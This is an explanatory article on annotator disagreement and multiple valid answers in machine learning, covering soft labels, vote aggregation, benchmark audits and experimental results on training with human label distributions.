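# Training and scoring models when several answers are correct

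## When a question has more than one right answer

In supervised machine learning, developers train a model on items that people have already labeled, rated or answered. An item is a single input, such as a photograph, an online comment or an exam question. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the human labels as closely as possible, and testing compares its outputs with labels not used in training. In both steps, developers usually assume that each item has one correct answer, which researchers call the gold label.

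An item's valid set contains every correct or defensible answer to it, and for many items that set has more than one member. Developers can still keep one label for such an item, train on the spread of human answers, or mark every acceptable answer. They can also build models that output a set of answers or decline to answer. Choosing among these options is difficult because items have several answers for quite different reasons.

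### Three questions

"Name a colour of the rainbow" is the easy case, because red and green are both correct and don't contradict each other. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Why Don't You Know?*: asked for an animal that lives in the desert, a system could confidently name any desert animal. A small change in wording can change how many answers are correct. For their experiments, they took a question asking for the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War, which has one complete answer, and rewrote it as an instruction to name one of them, which has two.

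A patient with fever and abdominal pain presents a different case. Appendicitis would explain both symptoms, and so would a kidney infection or an inflamed gallbladder. If the patient has only one of these, the other diagnoses are false, however defensible they are on the evidence so far, and two physicians who name different ones contradict each other. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use the term "impossibility" for cases like this, where the data do not contain enough information to determine the label. More medical knowledge would not settle the diagnosis without a scan, which distinguishes this case from ignorance. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of how well language models identify the source of their uncertainty, makes the same distinction. It uses "model uncertainty" for questions that have a unique answer the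 model cannot reach unaided, such as the date of an obscure treaty, and "data uncertainty" for questions that lack a unique answer because of ambiguity or missing information.

The question "Is this curt comment toxic?" differs from both. Suppose the comment is "Read the manual before you post." No scan will help, and sensible people still disagree because they interpret the comment differently or apply different standards. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) separate these two causes in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*. A task is ambiguous when it gives too little information to fix one interpretation, and vague when it doesn't make clear where to draw the line. Their example of ambiguity is a rater deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take the word as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers football fan and answer no. A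 Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Guerdan and colleagues count a response as valid if it is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, so both answers are valid here. They use the term "task indeterminacy" when some items have more than one correct response.

A single word can be both ambiguous and vague. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) contrast "harmful", which may mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, with "tall", which has one meaning but no particular height at which it starts to apply. But "harmful" is also vague, because borderline cases remain even after a rater has settled on emotional harm. "Toxic" is both ambiguous and vague too. The curt comment might be banter between old colleagues or a rebuke to a newcomer, and a reader who knows it was a rebuke must still decide how much rudeness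 counts as toxic.

The questions about the rainbow and the curt comment each have several valid answers, but red and green are true together, whereas "toxic" and "not toxic" each hold under a different reading or standard. Fixing the reading and the standard leaves one answer, though it may be a poor one. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline under which a comment is derogatory if it contains a word from a set list. Every comment then has a determinate label, but the evaluation still misleads if the list is badly written. They also reject the suggestion that test designers should leave ambiguous questions out, because many people regard the labelling of harmful content as inherently subjective and developers still need to test models on it.

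Goloburda and colleagues would have a model abstain or consult an outside source when it lacks knowledge, and ask the user what they meant when the question is ambiguous. The request for a desert animal requires none of these steps.

### Mistakes, which look the same

Raters also make mistakes when they tire, skim, or misread the instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

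A table of votes doesn't show whether annotators disagreed because of a mistake or for some other reason. Six votes for "toxic" and four against could come from ten attentive people who hold two standards, from ten people who each guessed at a missing piece of context, or from a clear case that four of them misread. Different causes need different remedies. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten members of annotation teams, recommend retraining or filtering careless annotators, rewriting unclear instructions, and reprocessing or removing items whose data cannot support a label. They also identify two other sources of disagreement: subjectivity, where the label depends on the rater's values or beliefs, and identity, where the wrong sort of annotator did the work, as when an AI system supplies ratings that were meant to express human preferences. They describe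 a study of annotation managers who often treated all low-agreement labels as errors, and who rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and declined to pay them. If the task was at fault, this was unfair and did nothing to improve the labels.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections of human preferences between model responses. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. That share depends on someone's judgement of what counts as an error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to work out how subjective a task is before deciding how to treat disagreement. This is sensible but hard, because, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out, people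 tend to infer that a task is subjective from the same disagreement they are trying to explain. Error and genuine variation can also occur in the same item.

Asking the same rater the same question twice would help, since a person with a settled standard should mostly repeat the answer and a distracted one often will not. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. Even when different raters agree, the label may be wrong, because they can all misunderstand an instruction in the same way.

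### Classifiers, reward models and judges

A classifier assigns an input to a category from a fixed list, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Its labels come from experts, crowdworkers and, increasingly, other AI systems. When several people label the same item, the team often keeps the majority answer. Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed a single gold label for later steps.

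A reward model gives a response a numerical score, which developers use to select among responses or to train another model to produce high-scoring ones. Its training labels are typically comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major public datasets of this kind either have a single annotator or merge several opinions into one consensus label.

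A judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of another model. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes two common tasks: answering yes or no about a property of one output, such as toxicity, and choosing between win, tie and lose for a pair of outputs. A judge can follow written instructions without training on the task, but its developers still need human ratings to check it. The instructions can be as vague as those given to people. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues recount that in 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts", because a law had prohibited such books.

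### Scores and probabilities

A typical classifier computes a raw score for each option. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If "toxic" has a score of 0.405 and "not toxic" a score of 0, the powers are about 1.5 and 1, and the probabilities are about 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and 1/2.5 = 0.4. The probabilities always sum to one, so one option's probability can rise only if the total for the others falls by the same amount. A model that gives the seven colours of the rainbow equal probabilities can give each at most 1/7, or about 0.14.

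Training needs a measure of how far these probabilities are from the label, so lower values are better. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which multiplies the target value of each option by the natural logarithm of the model's probability for it, adds up the products and reverses the sign. If the label is "toxic", a model that gave "toxic" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The Brier score instead adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the target values. With the same label, it is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.02 for 0.9 and 0.1.

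Giving a more confident answer improves a model's average score only when that answer is right often enough. If "toxic" is the label for six in ten comments of this sort, a model that reports 0.6 every time has an average Brier score of 0.48, while a model that reports 0.9 every time averages a worse 0.66. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

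Entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the options, measures how widely a distribution is spread, without reference to any label. A model that puts all its probability on one option has an entropy of 0, the split of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, and seven equally probable colours have an entropy of 1.95. Seven equally probable diagnoses have the same entropy as the colours, although the physician is in doubt and the person naming a colour is not.

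A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often its answers are right. Of 100 answers given with 0.85 confidence, 85 should be right. The confidence may be the model's own probability or a number it writes when asked. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), the model is prompted for a value between 0 and 1 and told that 0.85 means 85% confident. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to sentences that have no single correct ending. "The Eiffel Tower is in" has one well-defined continuation, but the result of a weighted coin flip has a natural distribution over heads and tails, and they argue that a model's probabilities should match it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the model should give "heads" a probability of 0.6.

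The rainbow sits badly with the ordinary definition. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.14 is right every time it answers "red".

### One item in five formats

Suppose that ten raters see the curt comment under forced choice, an instruction to pick exactly one option even when several seem right. Six say that it is toxic and four say that it is not. The annotator distribution, meaning the share of raters who chose each option, is 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no. The same item can then appear in any of these forms:

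| Format | Yes | No | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | "Yes" is right and "no" is wrong |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.4 | Each option has a probability, and the probabilities sum to one |
| Multi-label target | 1 | 1 | Each option has its own verdict, and here both are acceptable |
| Prediction set | included | included | The model outputs both options |
| Abstention | none | none | The model declines to answer |

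Models can be trained on hard labels, soft labels or multi-label targets, and a trained model can output a prediction set or abstain. These outputs depend on the model and its developer's requirements as well as on the votes. Suppose a model gives yes a probability of 0.6. If its developer wants the prediction set to contain the reference label nine times in ten, the set will often include both yes and no. If the developer lets the model answer only when its confidence is above 0.8, it will abstain.

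The hard label is the majority answer among the ten votes, and the soft label is each answer's vote count divided by ten. The meaning of a 0.6 in the soft label depends on the question. If six of ten raters call the comment toxic, 0.6 is a share of opinion about how to read it and where to draw the line. If six of ten physicians suspect appendicitis, 0.6 is also a share of opinion, and the chance that the patient has appendicitis may be quite different. If six of ten people answer "red" to the rainbow question, red is a popular choice, but blue is just as correct.

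The votes do not contain enough information to determine the multi-label target. A rater's response set is all the options the rater considers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) also describe a graded target, which records the probability that a rater's response set includes each option. These probabilities can sum to more than one. A six-to-four vote for "yes" could come from six raters who thought only "yes" was reasonable and four who thought only "no" was, which gives a graded target of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". It could also come from ten raters who all found both answers reasonable, six of whom happened to tick "yes", which gives a graded target of 1 for both.

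## The case for one label per item

Developers who keep one label per item can accept that people disagree but argue that much of the disagreement is error, and that a question with two right answers is usually badly written. They can also point out that somebody has to act on the output. A website must either publish a curt comment or block it, and a soft label of 0.6 and 0.4 doesn't settle which. Using the same labels also lets two laboratories compare their systems' scores directly when they test on the same 1,000 items.

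The inconsistency of some annotators in Xu and Jurgens's survey partly supports the point about error. Some of it is presumably carelessness, and there is no benefit in training a model to reproduce that.

### Scoring right and wrong

Accuracy, the most common score for classifiers, is the share of items on which the output matches the label. Suppose again that 60% of comments like the curt one are labeled "toxic". A model that always answers "toxic" is right 60% of the time. A model that imitates the raters by answering "toxic" at random six times in ten is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

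The same holds for any number of options. If option k is the label with probability p(k), and the model chooses it with probability q(k), expected accuracy is the sum of q(k) × p(k) over all options. That sum is a weighted average of the label probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the model reaches that maximum by always choosing the most common label. This is true regardless of label quality, so if most raters misread the instructions in the same way, a model gets the best score by predicting the labels that result.

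The result also depends on all mistakes being equally harmful. Suppose that blocking a harmless comment does twice as much harm as publishing a toxic one. Blocking the curt comment then has an expected harm of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and publishing it has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the website should publish it even though most raters called it toxic. The website still makes one decision, but it needs the 0.6 to do so, and a hard label doesn't record that number.

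### From votes to a label

Majority vote is the simplest way to turn several ratings into one label. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two are right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) derives how much annotation noise majority vote can tolerate and still reach the lowest possible error. But majority vote gives careless and careful raters equal weight, which wastes information when raters differ widely in skill.

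Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records in which observers make mistakes and the patient's true response is not available. Their model gives each item one hidden true label and each rater a table of error rates, such as how often a physician says "appendicitis" when the patient has it and when the patient doesn't. The model assumes that the raters' answers are independent of one another once the true label is fixed (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024).

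Suppose three physicians judge whether a patient with fever and abdominal pain has appendicitis. Physician A is right 95% of the time, whether or not the patient has it, and B and C are right 60% of the time. B and C say yes, and A says no. If the patient has appendicitis, the probability of these three answers is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. If the patient doesn't, it is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If half of such patients have appendicitis, the probability that this one doesn't is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018) = 0.89. Majority vote therefore returns "yes", while a model that accounts for each physician's accuracy returns "no". The model would return "yes" only if more than 89% of such patients had appendicitis.

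The physicians' error rates aren't given, so the model has to estimate them. It can start from a rough guess, such as the majority answer for each patient, and then alternate between two steps. One step computes the probability of each true label from the current error rates, as in the example. The other uses those probabilities to update the error rates and how common each label is. For this patient, A's "no" counts as 0.89 of a correct answer and 0.11 of a mistake. The steps repeat until the estimates settle. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the equations for both steps. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) proves that when raters behave as the model assumes, majority vote needs more ratings than the best methods to guarantee the same accuracy.

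The model estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with the others. If B and C share a mistake because they trained at the same clinic, their answers are not independent, and the model may rate them as more reliable than they are.

The curt comment causes a deeper problem, because the model assumes that each item has one true label. Suppose every rater is right 80% of the time and both labels are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for "toxic" then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote against divides them by 4, so six votes against four give odds of 16 to 1 for "toxic", a probability of 0.94. If 100 raters split 60 to 40, the odds are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. The raters are as divided as before, but the probability of "toxic" is now almost 1. A full calculation would also adjust the 80%, but it would still count the less common standard as rater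 error. GLAD, an extension that estimates the difficulty of each item, can give such a comment a less extreme probability, but only by treating it as a hard question with one answer.

Voting also discards the record of who gave which answer. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) found that modelling each rater separately and voting afterwards worked better than training on majority labels.

### Asking raters to check themselves

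Researchers can ask annotators to review their earlier answers to find out how much disagreement is error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither. Annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason.

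In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators initially chose all three labels, but only "neither" was still judged valid after a second reading, because the first sentence sets no upper limit on the price. The annotator who had chosen "false" rejected it on that reading, although two of the other three accepted it.

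By this test, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, so some of the disagreement did come from mistakes. But removing them only reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, or to 1.28 when the annotators' colleagues did the judging. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their items from a collection chosen for disagreement, so these figures don't show how common error is in ordinary data. An annotator who drops a label after reading other people's reasons may also have switched between two defensible answers rather than corrected an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reuses the two rounds of judgements to estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators consistently differ.

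Vote counts predicted the errors poorly. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them, only 35 of the 100 most suspect labels were errors. Ranking by the number of approvals from the other trained annotators raised this to 47.

Like the Dawid and Skene model, automatic error detection can fail because it learns from the ratings it is supposed to check. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested a method that trains a classifier on the existing labels and flags those to which the classifier gives a low probability. On a collection of scanned documents, the method estimated that 2% to 6% of the test labels were wrong. A human review, which took seven annotators about two years, found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages. Where many labels followed the same mistaken convention, the classifier had learned it.

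### Audits of test questions

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. One of their error types is "multiple correct answers". In a formal logic question, for example, the answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, though the two mean the same thing. In virology, the subject with the highest error rate, roughly a third of the sampled questions had a wrong key and 4% had several correct options. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model, ranked 16th on all the sampled virology questions and tied for first on those without errors.

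Some audits from 2026 found much higher rates. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) examined 1,682 multiple-choice questions about software engineering, and 727 of them (43.2%) did not support the designated answer as the only correct one. In one question, options A and C were identical, but only A was marked correct. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, audited 15 benchmark sets by collecting the questions that at least one strong model had got wrong. Of the issues it found, 12% were questions with several correct options.

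Coding benchmarks have a similar defect when their tests reject programs that work. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix reported faults in real software and grades the fixes with tests the models can't see. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details that the task had not specified. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. These defects remained even though three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's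 tasks were broken.

These cases weaken the argument from comparability. When a key arbitrarily accepts only one of several correct answers, a model can score well because it has seen the key. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the task did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included when the software had introduced that parameter.

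In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched seven benchmarks, including several for judges and reward models, for items on which stronger models match the answer key less often than weaker ones. Most of the flagged items had wrong labels. Others had duplicate options, answers that depend on a convention, or two responses of nearly equal quality. Land and Bikel think such items may be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but are poor for ranking models. They checked their method against a language model's verdicts, so the method's reported precision of 95% among the top 200 items measures agreement with that model.

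### Rewriting or dropping items

Repair works well when a fact or a proof settles the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed only 12. An earlier review had missed many of these errors. It rechecked a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. Reviewers also preferred repair for *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark. They removed 2 of its 380 questions and held back 19 for revision.

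Automatic rewriting is less dependable. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three language models revised flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but the revisions introduced new flaws into 56–68% of the questions.

Experts cannot repair some items either. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many academic fields. It kept 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain, in some cases because experts could not resolve a disagreement. It concentrated its repairs on mathematics, the sciences and computing, where others can check an answer. It put items that depend on subjective conventions in the uncertain group, which it published with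 notes on the sources of uncertainty. A developer who tests only on the other 1,811 questions will learn little about how a model handles questions that divide experts.

Dropping contested items causes the same problem in moderation. A filter might match the label on 98% of the comments that raters find clear, but its developer would still not know how it classifies a contested comment such as "Read the manual before you post."

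### When a narrower guideline is enough

The developer can narrow the question instead of dropping the comment. If the guideline defines a toxic comment as one that insults a person or group, "Read the manual before you post" is not toxic, and raters who would otherwise apply different standards can agree. *ReSTI* (2026), an audit of a benchmark about physical measurements, lists what a question must specify to have one verifiable answer, including the object, the time, the frame of reference and the unit. Using these rules, the auditors accepted 1,782 of 2,064 questions, some after correction.

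Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, argue that a single reference decision is justified when the written policy and the facts of the case determine it. In one tax benchmark they audited, the instructions say to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result, so only one answer is correct. The program that produced the answer key wrongly skipped this step, and restoring it changed 27 of 300 answers.

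A guideline can't supply missing evidence, however. Xiao and Cai also examined PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether a summarised series of actions broke a written policy. They found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. Either the summaries left out details that mattered or some of the labels are wrong, and the conflict alone doesn't show which. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input will be marked wrong on at least one item in every group. Similarly, a guideline that tells physicians to name the most probable diagnosis for the patient with abdominal pain may give them one answer to write down, but they still won't know which disease the patient has.

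Narrowing a question can also change what it tests. Another benchmark in Xiao and Cai's audit includes a question about who may accompany a worker to a grievance meeting, and the policy allows four kinds of companion. A second version excludes colleagues and union representatives, which leaves two correct answers. The benchmark's designers could add exclusions until only one was left, but the question would no longer test whether a model can list everyone who may attend. Similarly, "Name the colour on the outer edge of a rainbow" has one answer, but a person who can list all seven colours may not know which one is on the outer edge.

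The narrower guideline settles the label for the curt comment by choosing one standard over another. Raters can then apply that standard consistently, though they will still disagree about borderline insults, and people who preferred the other standard have no reason to think it was mistaken. A "maybe" option would record doubt, but the website would still have to publish the comment or block it. Developers can rewrite the questions in their own tests but not the ones users ask, and a request for the name of a colour of the rainbow is reasonable even though it has several correct answers.

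## The case for training on the spread of human answers

A developer who cannot narrow a question can still train on every rater's vote. For the curt comment, that means using a target of 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic" instead of using only the majority label. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that raters often disagree for genuine reasons, because a task is subjective or has several plausible answers, and that projects designed to minimise disagreement neglect this. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target and not a noisy measurement of one true label.

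If annotators vote six to four for "toxic" on each of ten comments, all ten get the hard label "toxic", and training on those labels pushes the model towards a probability of 1 for each. The website also loses a practical benefit, because it needs the 0.6 to weigh the two possible harms.

### What soft labels train a model to do

Let p(k) be the share of raters who chose option k, and q(k) the model's probability for it. Soft-label training uses the ordinary cross-entropy with the vote shares as target values. Because ln q(k) equals ln p(k) − ln (p(k)/q(k)), the loss splits into two parts:

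−Σ p(k) ln q(k) = −Σ p(k) ln p(k) + Σ p(k) ln (p(k)/q(k))

The loss is the sum of the entropy of the votes, which training cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities q(k) are from the vote shares p(k). The divergence is never negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x, the sum of p(k) ln (q(k)/p(k)), which is the divergence with its sign reversed, is at most the sum of q(k) − p(k). That last sum is 0 because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The divergence is 0 only if q(k) = p(k) for every option, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the vote shares exactly.

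For the curt comment, the entropy of the votes is 0.67. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.98, of which 0.31 is KL divergence. A model that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.67 and a divergence of 0, the lowest possible values for this item.

Swapping p and q gives reverse KL, Σ q(k) ln (q(k)/p(k)), which weights each option by the model's probability instead of the raters' share. Singh and colleagues reject it, wrongly claiming that for votes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the first option. Reverse KL is ln (1/0.6) = 0.51 at that point and 0 when the model matches the votes. The collapse they describe can happen when a model can't represent the target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, but a softmax over three options can produce 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The error doesn't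 affect their experiments, which use forward KL. Forward KL also suits their purpose because it grows without limit as the model's probability for an option that some raters chose approaches zero.

### Results on images and text

Much of this research goes back to *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 votes per image from 2,571 online workers, who each sorted 200 images. The researchers then trained eight image classifiers on the original labels and again on the votes. Training on the votes raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on photographs that fit the categories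 loosely, such as zebras filed under "horse". Cross-entropy improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the loosely fitting photographs, mainly because the classifiers became much less confident when they were wrong.

Almost any softening of the labels might do that, so Peterson and colleagues included a control in which every image of a cat, for example, had the same target, the average of all votes on cats. For one standard network, a ResNet, cross-entropy against held-out votes was 0.57 after further training on the original labels, 0.42 with the category averages and 0.35 with each image's own votes. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about which categories people confuse in general, and the rest from information about particular images, such as which cats look like dogs. Training on votes sometimes gave a slightly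 worse fit to the original labels. For the most accurate network, cross-entropy against those labels was 0.10 after training on votes and 0.07 after training on the labels themselves.

Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison on three datasets with more disagreement. One is a set of 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H, sampled so that disputed images are well represented. POPQUORN contains politeness ratings of texts, with an average of 6.7 ratings per text. ChaosNLI has 100 votes on each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, for the same true, false or neither task that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used. Its creators deliberately chose contested pairs from two older datasets, those on which only three of the five original labels agreed (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020).

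Singh and colleagues left large pretrained models unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, ten times for each kind of label:

| Dataset | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, hard labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.75% | 55.30% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| CIFAR-10H, disputed images | 78.51% | 78.14% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| POPQUORN | 52.00% | 51.98% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

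Accuracy rose significantly on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two. KL divergence fell on all three, by 13%, 32% and 16%. The average reduction is about 20%, although Singh and colleagues report it as 32%, which is the figure for the images alone. They also measured whether a model is less certain about the items that divide raters more, by correlating the entropy of its probabilities with the entropy of the votes. On ChaosNLI this correlation rose from 0.130 to 0.284, which is still low.

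Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) tested 14 training methods on six datasets in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*. In the 2025 version of the paper, they report that training on soft labels or on the separate votes often performs best across metrics.

Language models that write their answers as text can also learn from votes. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model with 7 billion parameters write out a probability for each option, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the votes closely. They measured closeness with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On ChaosNLI, this training reduced the distance from 0.375 to 0.181. Rewarding the model for favouring the majority answer instead raised the distance to 0.477, so it estimated human disagreement worse than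 before training. Majority training raised accuracy from 60.3% to 69.9%, but training on the votes raised it to 76.8%. The advantage was much smaller for judging emotion in recorded speech, where each item had only 5 to 12 votes. There the distance was 0.580 with majority labels and 0.544 with the votes.

Wu and colleagues also multiply each reward by the entropy of the votes, so that contested items count for more. But their training formula, as written, divides the differences between an item's rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards, which almost entirely cancels the multiplier. The weighting may therefore not have caused the drop in distance from 0.192 to 0.181.

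### Showing the model one vote at a time

The fractions don't have to appear in the loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared soft labels with a procedure that draws one of an image's votes at random at the start of each epoch, meaning each pass through the training data, and treats it as a hard label. If the draw for the curt comment is "toxic" with probability 0.6, the loss is −ln q(toxic) six times in ten and −ln q(not toxic) four times in ten. The average is −0.6 ln q(toxic) − 0.4 ln q(not toxic), which is the soft-label loss. In general, when y is a vote drawn from p:

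E[−ln q(y)] = Σ p(k) × (−ln q(k))

Hard labels drawn from the votes also give the same average gradient as soft labels. With a hard label, the gradient with respect to the raw scores is the model's probabilities, q, minus the label, written as 1 for the drawn option and 0 for the others. The drawn labels average to p, so the average gradient is q − p, as with soft labels. The draw only adds noise, with a total variance of 1 − Σ p(k)², which is 0 for a unanimous item and 0.48 for a split of six to four. This substitution doesn't work for reverse KL, because reverse KL contains the logarithm of each vote share, and a single vote doesn't supply that.

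Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a ResNet on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10H, using sampled votes, soft labels or majority labels. They scored it by its cross-entropy against the votes on the other 2,000 images (soft negative log-likelihood), where lower is better. With all the votes available, sampled votes and soft labels were practically equal, at 0.5052 and 0.5096, while majority labels scored 0.7284. Accuracy differed far less, at 87.0% for sampled votes, 86.9% for soft labels and 85.7% for majority labels.

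With five simulated votes per image, sampling scored 0.5599 and soft labels 0.5860 (lower is better). Single votes beat soft labels in all 12 comparisons, which covered three ways of delivering the votes, including cycling through an image's votes in a fixed order, with 5, 10, 25 and 50 votes per image. Since sampling and soft labels have the same expected objective, the difference must come from the course of training. Perhaps the noise keeps the network from fitting a handful of votes too exactly. The evidence for an advantage is thin, because it comes from one dataset with five runs per setting, and none of the 12 differences is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes (0.5628) than with 25 (0.5388), which suggests that chance can move these averages by about as much as the choice of method.

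Redrawing the votes mattered more. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each sampled vote for 5 epochs, the score worsened from 0.5027 to 0.5458, and keeping it for 50 worsened it to 0.6689. Training lasted 200 epochs, so in the last case the network saw only four sampled votes per image and had plenty of time to memorise each one. This is relevant to the preference datasets with a single annotator per comparison. In principle, a model could still learn the right probabilities from them by averaging the votes on many similar items, but a model that can memorise individual items may not do this.

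### How many raters are enough

CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI have 50 to 100 votes per item, which few developers could afford to collect. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how much of the benefit survives with fewer. He trained a language model on ChaosNLI with soft labels made from random subsets of the 100 votes, and compared it with the same model trained on majority labels. The table gives the share of the full improvement that each number of raters achieved:

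| Raters per item | Improvement in KL | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Ten raters per item are nearly enough if a model has to come close to the votes on average, but it takes 20 to 50 if the model has to identify which items divide people. A small sample often shows the most popular answer but measures disagreement poorly. If people split 60 to 40 on a comment, three raters will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the comment will look uncontested. Ten raters will all agree less than 1% of the time.

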